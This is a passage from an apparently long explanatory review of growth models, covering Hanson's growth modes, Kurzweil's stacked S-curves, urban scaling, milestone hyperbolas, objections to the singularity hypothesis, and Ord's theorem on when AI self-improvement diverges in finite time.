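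Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gave a different explanation, based on investment. In slow growth, people's preference for having things sooner limits the returns on investment. In fast growth, the limit is how much wealth the world has to invest. This gives an economy two distinct speeds without relying on scale. However, the argument concerned slow and fast growth in general, and Hanson did not fit it to the three historical modes.

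If the two-sector picture is right, we should see the new sector growing at its later rate before the transition. Farming populations do seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before 5000 BCE. Hanson suggests that science was the equivalent early sector for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that modern growth comes from the way networks of specialists spread knowledge.

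The match between the growth of science and Hanson's industrial doubling times is weak evidence because it depends on what one counts. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so science can match either of his industrial doubling times or neither. It would also have been hard to choose the right sector in advance, since industry in 1400 was not growing especially fast compared with other sectors.

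### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson forecasts a fourth human growth mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The forecast of the next doubling time is less precise than it sounds. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are independent draws from a normal distribution, three draws this close together give a 95% range of about half a week to seven weeks. But one of the three is the jump from animal brains to human hunters, which compares the size of an organ with the output of a species. Without it, the two remaining draws give a range of an hour and a half to seven years, and seven years would mean no speed-up. The narrower range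 therefore depends on the least comparable of the three data points. The forecast also depends on when the hunting mode began. If it began around 200,000 BCE, the jump to farming was only about 24-fold, and a jump of that size from industry would give a doubling time of three months.

Changing the model has a similar effect. With the four-term sum, the same method gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years.

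The date is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, then under the CES model it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, it ends in 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings of each mode's own term while it dominates, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Together these dates suggest a transition some time in the century after Hanson wrote, but they span 144 years, and two had already passed.

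Hanson's illustrative transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. The year before, the effect is less than 0.4%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. The transition is this fast because the doubling time is short. If the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and combines with the old economy as gradually as industry did with farming, its weight goes from 10% to 90% in three years. If it doubles once a year, with the same power $a$, the changeover takes about 80 years. A jump to annual doubling could therefore be well under way for decades without looking like a revolution.

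Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the twentieth century with the actual record. The four-term sum predicts that output would rise 35-fold, close to the true figure of 37. The CES model predicts only a 22-fold rise, because it puts the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, is close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

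The 35-fold prediction is impressive, since output had never before grown that fast over a century. But the test is not quite blind, because Hanson chose a sequence of exponentials, and how many to use, already knowing how the twentieth century turned out. The test also checks how well the models follow a transition already under way in 1900. It offers no evidence that they can predict one that has not started, which the forecast of a fourth mode requires.

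### How many doublings industry has left

A Bayesian calculation can use the same history more cautiously. It assumes that every doubling of output carries the same chance of being the last in its mode, and that this chance is unknown. Start with a standard prior that favours no particular value (the Jeffreys prior), then update it on hunting's 8.9 doublings, farming's 7.6 and the roughly ten that industry has lasted so far. The probability that industry continues for more than $n$ further doublings is then

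$$P(n) = \left(\frac{26.5}{26.5 + n}\right)^2$$

The 26.5 is the total number of doublings observed across the three modes, and the power is 2 because two of the modes have ended.

This gives a 14% chance that the industrial mode ends within two doublings, or about forty years if output doubles every twenty. The median is eleven more doublings, or over two centuries. Raising the chance of a transition within forty years to 50% would take evidence beyond the historical record, and that evidence would have to be about six times as likely if the transition comes in that time as if it doesn't. Progress in AI could be such evidence.

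The result depends heavily on how the lengths of modes are assumed to be distributed. With a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long modes, the probability of an end within two doublings drops to about 5% and the median rises to about 175 further doublings. Output would then grow by a factor of about $10^{52}$ within one mode, which is hard to believe. The constant-chance assumption, however, ignores how similar the lengths of hunting and farming were. If modes last eight or nine doublings, the end of the industrial mode is overdue. Two completed modes are too few to determine which of these assumptions is right.

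In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a third approach, which they associate with Hanson. It extrapolates the share of the economy that AI has automated, and because that share is very small, it gives an estimate of centuries. They prefer to count the core abilities that AI still needs before it could affect the economy very broadly, perhaps by accelerating growth tenfold. The example of the two sectors partly supports them, because a sector that doubles every year is a tiny share of the total for most of the time before it takes over. A small share is therefore poor evidence of a long wait unless its growth rate is also known.

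### If the jumps kept coming

Like the hyperbola, this model can have output reach infinity at a finite date, though in steps. This happens if every mode lasts for about the same number of doublings and every jump multiplies the growth rate by about the same factor. Each mode then takes a small fraction of the time of the one before, so the durations add up to a finite total. The mode after industry would last about four months, and the next one less than a day.

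The returns exponent $r$ for this series of jumps can be calculated from Hanson's table. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times in the move to farming. The growth rate therefore rose with output to the power 7.9/8.9, or 0.89, which makes $r$ about 1.89. The same calculation for farming and the jump to industry gives 1.95. Both values are close to the 2 in Kremer's theory of population and ideas. In effect, Hanson's jumps follow a hyperbola, and the hyperbolic and series-of-jumps views differ mainly about what happens between the jumps and whether the jumps continue.

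Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* raises this as an objection and proposes smaller and smaller jumps. If the speed-up was 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry, it might be 15-fold next time, which would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to one. Computing has improved at about that rate. But two jumps are too few to establish that the speed-ups are shrinking, and the 60-fold figure uses industry's observed doubling time. The CES estimate of 6.3 years gives a 144-fold speed-up instead.

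Hanson does not expect an endless series of jumps. His argument depends on only one more, after which physical limits would probably constrain growth. Even a growth mode in which the economy doubled every two years for twenty doublings, more than in any mode so far, would end after forty years.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky objects that there is no strong reason to think growth modes follow a pattern, but he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. His main point is that the choice between one curve and several modes matters less for the coming century than it seems, since both extrapolations lead to a dramatic acceleration and then to physical limits. That is true if another jump comes. Unlike a hyperbola, a sequence of modes is also compatible with no further jump, in which case growth continues at its present rate.

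### From weeks to months, and from decades to centuries

Estimates based on how an economy with advanced AI might work mostly give slower growth than Hanson's extrapolation. In a separate model of Hanson's, quoted in a reader's comment on his blog Overcoming Bias, machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, so that output doubles every 18 months. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, who uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The research group Forethought summarises his main answer as roughly one doubling a year. This is an estimate of what would be possible, not of how likely such an economy is.

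Even a doubling every year or so would be a jump of about the size that *Singularity, part 2* proposes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think no such jump is close. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but expect long delays before output responds. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast does not rule out a new growth mode, since a sector can grow fast for years before it noticeably raises total growth. But it would put any visible transition at least a decade away.

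Hanson's forecast has changed over time. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) said that the economy might change modes "within the next 50 years or so" and then have a doubling time of between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision puts the transition within a century and the doubling time at perhaps two weeks, while another version of the abstract describes the evidence as weak and says only that the doubling time would be measured in days instead of years. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson expected the new mode within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, or seventy years.

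Hanson most recently restated the forecast in full in *AI risk again*, published on Overcoming Bias after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and output might then double every few months or faster. This longer doubling time comes from applying a 60-fold jump to the observed doubling time of fifteen years instead of the fitted six. The looser date is a bigger concession, because a forecast that allows several centuries gives little guidance about this century.

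Hanson has since treated AI mainly as something that could bring changes forward. In a reply to readers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that AI might hasten some things that were going to happen anyway, but did not say when it would reach human level. By October 2026 most of Hanson's posts were about cultural drift, the worry that modern societies change their values with nothing to correct their mistakes. In one post, Hanson warns that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless they find better ways to adapt.

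## The case for bursts of growth that end in plateaus

In Hanson's history, growth never stops, because each new mode takes over while the old one is still expanding. In other models, an innovation starts a burst of growth that uses up whatever was driving it, and growth then stalls or reverses until another innovation arrives. Over centuries, such bursts can add up to a steady exponential, something much faster, or a single rise followed by a long plateau, depending mostly on the time between bursts.

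### Kurzweil's stacked S-curves

In the optimistic version, there is almost no wait between bursts of growth. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes progress with any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, as an S-curve that flattens when the method nears its limits. A different method then replaces it and starts its own S-curve.

The inventor Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five computing technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, yet the combined curve has no plateau. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The S-curves for each technology therefore joined into one curve whose growth rate rose over time, though Kurzweil stresses that the rate stays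 finite at every date.

Processor performance kept rising after clock speeds stalled, which shows how one source of growth can take over from another. A commenter in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that new processors kept outperforming the Pentium 4 chips of about 2005 by the factor expected from Moore's law (the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years), even though some ran at half the clock speed.

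Long-run growth depends heavily on how soon each new method follows the last. Suppose every method improves performance 1,000-fold over 20 years and then stops. If the next method is ready immediately, performance grows 41% a year in the long run. If there is always a 20-year gap, the long-run rate is 19%, and performance is flat half the time. The shape of a single S-curve can't be used to predict which will happen.

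Critics compare technology to the rabbits that multiplied in Australia until food and space ran short. Kurzweil answers that technology draws on the tools from the previous round and on human ingenuity in a changing market, which don't run short in the same way. He expects that the physical limits of matter and energy won't matter for a couple of centuries. His argument explains why new methods keep appearing, but not why each should appear before growth slows. Five methods in a row is a good record, although people tend to plot the technologies that kept improving.

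### Why big cities might grow without limit

A theory of cities makes the timing of innovations its central problem. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They found that many quantities $Y$ follow a power of the population $N$:

$$Y = Y_0N^{\beta}$$

| Quantity | β | Rise when population doubles | Cities |
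|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 141% | US, 2001 |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 123% | US, 2003 |
| Economic output | 1.15 | 122% | China, 2002 |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 117% | US, 2002 |
| Household water use | 1.01 | 101% | China, 2002 |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 78% | Germany, 2002 |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 71% | US, 2001 |

Total demand for the things each person needs individually grows in proportion to population. Infrastructure grows more slowly because people share it. Anything that depends on people meeting, including both patents and disease, grows faster than population.

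The growth equation comes from a budget. A city needs resources $R$ per year to maintain each resident and $E$ to add a new one. If it spends everything on these two purposes, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

With $\beta$ below 1, upkeep gradually takes up all the available resources, and the population levels off at $(Y_0/R)^{1/(1-\beta)}$. Animals grow this way because their metabolic rate rises only with about the three-quarter power of their mass. With $\beta$ equal to 1, growth is exponential.

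When $\beta$ is above 1, there is a threshold at $N = (R/Y_0)^{1/(\beta-1)}$, where output just covers upkeep. A city below the threshold shrinks. In a city above it, output outruns upkeep by a widening margin, and the population goes to infinity after

$$t_c = -\frac{E}{(\beta-1)R}\ln\left(1 - \frac{R}{Y_0}N_0^{1-\beta}\right)$$

where $N_0$ is the starting population. Far above the threshold the upkeep term hardly matters, and the equation becomes $dA/dt = kA^r$ with $r = \beta$.

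No city can reach that date, because resources run short first. In the equation, a shortage acts like a fall in $Y_0$, which raises the threshold. If the threshold rises above the city's population, growth turns into decline, and the decline feeds on itself just as the growth did. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore expect stagnation and eventually collapse, unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle.

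### Many singularities, each one avoided

Each innovation starts a new growth cycle from a larger initial population, $N_0$, and the time to divergence shrinks roughly as $1/N_0^{\beta-1}$. "Multiple singularities" here means a series of these divergences, each avoided by an innovation before it is reached. Because each cycle leaves less time than the last, a city needs major innovations at an ever faster pace to keep growing.

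The time before a singularity shortens only slowly as cities grow, however. Bettencourt and colleagues take $E/R$, roughly the time a person needs to become productive, to be 20 years, and estimate that a city of one million has about 50 years before its singularity, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.1. On the same assumptions, a city of ten million has about 40 years, and a single city of ten billion, more people than the world now contains, would still have about 20.

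The historical evidence for the theory is the population of New York. Its growth rate went through several periods of acceleration, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns between them. The lengths of these periods fit the formula with $\beta = 1.09$. One city with a handful of cycles illustrates the theory but does little to confirm it.

Another problem is that the exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, whereas the equation requires the exponent for a single city as it grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a 2019 study of Sweden, finds that the two exponents differ. When a Swedish city doubled in size, its average wage rose by 9.4%, but a city twice as large as another paid only 3.9% more. Those figures imply values of $\beta$ of about 1.13 and 1.06. In the rough formula for a city of one million, raising $\beta$ from 1.06 to 1.13 moves the singularity from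 about 170 years away to about 26.

*Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* uses data on individuals in Sweden, Russia and the United States, and attributes 36 to 80% of big cities' extra output to the people at the very top of each distribution. This doesn't change the city totals, but it weakens the idea that a big city speeds everyone up.

Suppose the resets do keep coming. If the first cycle lasts 100 years and each later one is 30% shorter, the cycles last 100, 70, 49, 34 years and so on. Together they take

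$$100 + 70 + 49 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.7} \approx 333 \text{ years}$$

The tenth cycle lasts four years and the twentieth about six weeks. Society can avoid every singularity in the series and still face a date by which it needs infinitely many innovations. *Save 2050* (2026) applies this reasoning to present-day cities and concludes that postponing the singularity does not solve the problem permanently if the intervals keep shrinking. It also describes as plausible, though not established, that an urban singularity and an AI singularity could occur in the same historical period. The city data give no reason to expect the two to coincide.

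Ord proves that a singularity requires both infinitely many steps in a finite time and total gains with no upper bound. Suppose infinitely many cycles of innovation fit into the time before year 333. If every cycle doubles some quantity, the quantity becomes infinite in that year. But if the quantity starts at 1, gains 1 in the first cycle and then gains half as much in each cycle as in the one before, it levels off towards 3 without ever passing it, even though the innovation is endless.

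In the city model, a city would need more people than exist before its cycles could converge. With $\beta$ at 1.1, it has to grow about 35-fold in one cycle for the next cycle to be 30% shorter. Starting from a million residents, it would need over 40 billion after three cycles. Convergence is more plausible for quantities such as ideas or computing power, which have no comparable limit.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* attributes waves of progress to the time each innovation needs to spread. It also describes a model of "logistic escalation", in which ever shorter and steeper S-curves end in a singularity. But innovations differ in size and speed, and their waves overlap, so even if the theory were right, clean cycles would be hard to find and progress would probably look like almost random fluctuations around a rising trend.

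### A singularity date as a turning point

If the intervals between innovations have been shrinking towards zero at a particular date, the trend cannot continue past that date. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, argues that the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change declines.

Korotayev analyses two lists of turning points. The forecaster Theodore Modis compiled one with 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, and Kurzweil later used it. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled the other, which has 20 and begins with the origin of life. Dividing one by the gap between successive milestones gives a rate of milestones per year, and for Modis's list the best fit is

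$$\text{rate} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. Panov's list gives 1.886 over $2027 - t$. Both fits account for 99.9% of the variation. An exponential, which is what Kurzweil thought the list showed, accounts for only 28% in Modis's case. Because the numerator is about 2, the wait for the next milestone is always about half of the time left. This is the shrinking-cycle series again, with cycles that shorten by about half instead of 30%.

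Taken literally, the formula predicts nearly five milestones between 2000 and the start of 2026, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the invention of agriculture. Advanced AI would be a strong candidate for one, but it is hard to name four more. Modis made a similar objection to an exponential reading, which would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century.

Korotayev's main reason for expecting a slowdown is world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same date and left it in the early 1970s. He thinks economic and technological growth began to slow at about the same time. Growth could slow in this way without stagnating, because half of the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point of a logistic curve, as the physicist David LePoire points out in a passage Korotayev quotes. Kurzweil looks at the same milestones and expects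 the next S-curve to begin on schedule, while Korotayev expects growth to slow across the whole series of S-curves.

The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because people know recent history in more detail and so list more of it. Both lists have roughly two or three entries for each tenfold step back in time, and any list with that property produces a hyperbola whose singularity falls close to the date of writing. Two authors working around 2003 would therefore get similar singularity dates even from completely different sources. Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, but was persuaded by the match between the fits, which this bias could explain.

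Population figures do not have this problem, so the slowdown in population growth is better evidence of a real change in trend. But falling birth rates caused that slowdown, and they do not necessarily slow the growth of knowledge in the same way.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) had already tried to reconcile the slowdown with a true singularity. It compared population growth to a coin spinning on a table. In theory the coin should wobble infinitely many times before it stops, but friction stops it sooner. Population growth similarly peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the paper's fitted date for the singularity, a gap of only 4% of the period the data cover. The analogy is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both faster and slower growth would count in its favour.

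### Inventions as combinations of older inventions

One explanation for the acceleration in these curves is that new things are combinations of old ones. Ten components have 1,023 possible combinations (counting single components), and twenty have over a million. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* traces the idea to the economist Brian Arthur and notes that it implies faster-than-exponential growth, with a singularity at a finite date.

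Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, derive Korotayev's curve from this idea. Let $M$ be the number of things invented so far. Any combination of them might yield something new, but a combination of $i$ things succeeds with a probability proportional to $\alpha^i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so bigger combinations are less likely to work. Adding up all the combinations gives

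$$\frac{dM}{dt} \approx \nu(1+\alpha)^M$$

where $\nu$ sets the timescale. Each new invention multiplies the pace by $1 + \alpha$. If $\rho$ is that pace, the number of new things per year, then

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \ln(1+\alpha)\,\rho^2$$

which is hyperbolic growth with $r = 2$. For Modis's milestones the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.67, so each milestone makes the next ones come 67% faster.

Their derivation also shows a mistake in comparing the milestones with population. The two formulas look the same, but von Foerster's hyperbola gives the number of people, while the one for milestones gives only the rate at which they occur. The total number of milestones rises much more slowly, as a logarithm.

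Bellina and colleagues derive population growth from the model by allowing only combinations of two, reasoning that reproduction involves pairs. This makes births proportional to $N^2$. But having more possible partners doesn't lead people to have more children, so Kremer's account, in which a larger population has more ideas, explains the same curve better.

The infinity comes from treating time as continuous, as in Roodman's model, and it disappears if new combinations become available only at fixed intervals. Old inventions can also drop out of use. Bellina and colleagues cite a model by Solé and colleagues in which this ageing sometimes prevents a singularity.

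The number of American patents, the data set closest to invention, grew exponentially, but at a slower rate after about 1860. The number of codes the patent office uses to classify technologies grew only linearly until about 1980. The huge number of possible combinations may therefore matter less than the slow arrival of new components.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement would then carry it far beyond. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis usually mean machines at least two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so the acceleration has to last. A short burst could level off after an impressive rise, as population growth did. Thorstad considers lasting acceleration so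 unusual that claims of it need very strong evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy discoveries are made first, and replacing human researchers with AI would not replenish them. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

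A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that growth can accelerate anyway if research output rises faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. One of Thorstad's examples supports this. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, even though research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, because companies spent far more on research. Over about 21 doublings, this means each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. That is well below the 100% increase at which Solomonoff's loop would stop accelerating.

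The calculation assumes that machines do all of the research and that all of it speeds up together, which Thorstad disputes next. If steps that take up a tenth of a process's time cannot go any faster, making the rest infinitely fast speeds up the whole only tenfold. Mining materials, building factories and generating power are likely candidates for such a bottleneck. A fixed bottleneck would still permit one large jump in the pace of research. After that, progress would slow as new ideas became harder to find, because the researchers could no longer speed up to compensate.

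Chipmakers also face physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips need more power and risk overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may get around each obstacle, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they do. Kurzweil also predicted that flat chips would reach their limits, but he treated this as the start of the next S-curve, so the two again disagree about how long the next period of growth will take to arrive.

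Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. An extra 400 points in a chess rating means about ten times the odds of winning, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon has since become one.

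### How far away the ceiling is

The best reply is that growth must end, but the limit may be far above the human level. People are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Individuals differ widely in ability, and science still gains from more people and more specialisation, so there is no sign of a limit close to the human level. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, then, as Ord argues, growth can explode long before it levels off.

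A ceiling can be added to the hyperbola in the same way as to the exponential:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Let $A$ start at 1 and grow 3% a year at first, with the ceiling $K$ at 1,000. It reaches 500, half the ceiling, after 33.5 years. Without a ceiling, it would have gone to infinity after 33.3 years. Steady growth of 3% a year would take 207 years to reach 500. So a ceiling a thousand times above the start barely delays the explosion, and data from the first thirty years would show no sign of the ceiling. Similarly, the S-curves fitted to AI test results cannot determine where those results will level off.

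This answers the argument from ultimate limits, but bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could still bring $r$ below 1 long before AI gets near any physical limit. World population similarly stopped growing hyperbolically while there was still food and space for billions more people.

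## The case for growth faster than exponential that never diverges

Ord argues that accelerating growth need not reach infinity at a finite date, even if no ceiling or bottleneck stops it. It does in the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, where every exponent above 1 gives a hyperbola, but Ord argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Once a model includes the time an AI system needs to build its successor, explosive growth usually keeps speeding up without ever diverging.

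### How long the climb to infinity takes

Ord replaces $kA^r$ with an unspecified function $f(A)$, where $A$ is the capability of AI systems:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

At that speed, a small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. Adding up these times for every gain between the starting level $A_0$ and infinity gives the date of the singularity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the integral is finite, $A$ diverges at $t^*$. If it is infinite, $A$ still passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. (Ord also requires $f$ to stay above zero, since growth would otherwise stall on the way.)

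For $f(A) = kA^2$ the integral is $1/(kA_0)$, which is finite. For $f(A) = kA$ it is infinite, as it should be for an exponential. Between them lies

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\ln A$$

The growth rate here, $k\ln A$, rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but the rate rises too slowly to produce a singularity. Doubling $A$ from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$ takes roughly $1/(kn)$, so successive doublings take about a half, a third, then a quarter of some fixed time. The total time grows without limit, because the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$ does. If instead $dA/dt = kA^2$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite.

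The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially:

$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{kt}}$$

The table compares it with the exponential and the $r = 2$ hyperbola from the first section. Values are multiples of the starting level. All three curves grow 3% a year at first, and in the two accelerating ones the growth rate itself initially rises by 3% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola, r = 2 |
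|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.28 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 33⅓ | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 20 | 190 million | – |

The accelerating curves differ by less than 1% after ten years. By year 100 the double exponential is growing 60% a year, but it never reaches a singularity.

Multiplying the growth rate $A\ln A$ by $\ln(\ln A)$ gives a triple exponential, and each further logarithm adds another level. None of these curves diverges in finite time, but all are close to doing so, because raising the last factor in any of the growth rates to a power above 1 makes the integral for the time to reach infinite $A$ finite.

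Ord gives a simpler example. Suppose capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Many readers of the economic models would call this hyperbolic. If the pattern continues and the percentages are continuously compounded rates, then

$$A(t) = A_0e^{0.05t^2}$$

with $t$ in months. That is about a 1,300-fold rise in the first year and a 3-trillion-fold rise in two, but it is finite at every date. The reciprocal of the growth rate, which falls in a straight line to zero under hyperbolic growth, goes 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 months and never gets to zero. A hyperbola through the first two readings would already be infinite by the third.

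### Could AI research follow such a curve?

Ord suggests one way $f(A)$ could take the form $A\ln A$. Let $A$ be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to $\ln A$. Their total contribution is then proportional to $A\ln A$. Kurzweil had proposed the same form, for the same reason, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred it partly because it avoids infinity, which seemed hard to get "from a finite world".

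Ord grants that the zone between exponential and divergent growth is narrow in this kind of model, and that research getting harder could easily push growth out of it. But this can take a very long time. If increasing difficulty changes the equation to $dA/dt = kA^{0.99}\ln A$, growth is no longer super-exponential in the long run, yet the growth rate keeps rising until $A$ reaches about $10^{43}$ before it starts to fall. The integral classifies curves by their behavior as $A$ goes to infinity, which can be a poor guide to growth over any range that matters.

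The stronger case for growth that never diverges comes from dropping the assumption that AI improves itself continuously. With only the argument so far, such growth would be a curiosity, as Ord says.

### When each generation takes time

A microphone near its own speaker howls because the sound travels round a loop and gets louder each time. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps almost too short to hear. The loops in AI research have longer steps. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, through months for better pretraining, to seconds for better scaffolds, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools.

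Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ trips round the loop. Each trip adds an amount that depends on the current level:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, the smooth equation $dA/dt = A^2$, with time counted in generations, diverges after exactly one generation. The stepwise version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then about $10^{13}$, which is roughly double exponential growth. With $f(A) = e^A$, it grows as a tower of exponentials that gains a level at each step. In both stepwise cases, every term is still finite.

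If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by that date is also finite. The same holds if generations get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

Doubling time hides the distinction because it depends on both how long a step takes and how much it adds. If each generation in the sequence above takes six months, the doubling time falls from six months to 17 days by the fifth step. It keeps shrinking towards zero, although the generation time never changes.

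### Ord's theorem

Now let the generation time vary, and call the $n$th one $T_n$. Ord's theorem, which the previous section applied to cycles of innovation, says that capability diverges at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad A_n \text{ grows without bound}$$

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox of a runner who covers ever smaller fractions of a track. Generation times can fall towards zero without meeting it. Suppose the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ years, so the first four take a year, six months, four months and three months. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a million take 14.4. After twenty years each generation lasts about a tenth of a second, and there is still no singularity. If the $n$th generation takes $1/2^n$ years instead, the first three take six months, three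 months and six weeks, and infinitely many generations fit within one year. Solomonoff's series, in which the time also halves, satisfies the theorem for the same reason. Moravec found a similar threshold for computers that speed up their own development. They reach a singularity if the speed of the $n$th generation is proportional to $n^2$, but not if it is proportional to $n$.

Capability can grow slowly and still reach a singularity. It can gain one unit per generation, or even $1/n$ units in the $n$th generation, as long as the total has no upper limit. Ord explains this with the slope of the curve, which is the rise of each step divided by its length. The slope can become infinite in finite time only if the length shrinks to zero, however large the finite rises are.

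Meeting one requirement can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. If the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ years, $A$ never diverges, even when each generation multiplies it by $2^A$. If the $n$th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, $A$ diverges, even when each generation adds only $1/n$ to it.

The word "singularity" looks less important once the examples have numbers. If both curves start at 1, the one that never diverges passes $10^{600}$ in just over two years. The one with the singularity takes about 100.6 years, and a year before that it has gained only about 461. A policymaker would have far more reason to worry about the first curve.

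The theorem also distinguishes better AI from faster AI development, which arguments for an intelligence explosion often conflate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, likewise warns that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next. It lists rising validation costs among the possible constraints. If better systems take longer to test, generation times could even increase.

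### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes AI better. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably run out of improvements soon. The slower loops could get much faster, but each seems likely to have some minimum duration.

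If each generation takes some minimum time and brings a fixed percentage gain, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. The table illustrates these phases with invented numbers. Each generation doubles $A$. People working alone need 12 months per generation, and as AI takes over the work, each generation takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. The ceiling on $A$ is about $10^{18}$ times the starting level.

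| Phase | Years | Generation time | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential at human speed | before 0 | 12 months | doubles every year |
| Super-exponential climb | 0 to 9.2 | falls from 12 months to 1 | doubling time shrinks |
| Exponential at machine speed | 9.2 to about 12 | 1 month | doubles every month |
| Plateau | after about 12 | 1 month | levels off near the ceiling |

Without the minimum, $A$ would go to infinity in year 10. Instead, it rises 17-million-fold and then settles into steady growth, 12 times as fast as before.

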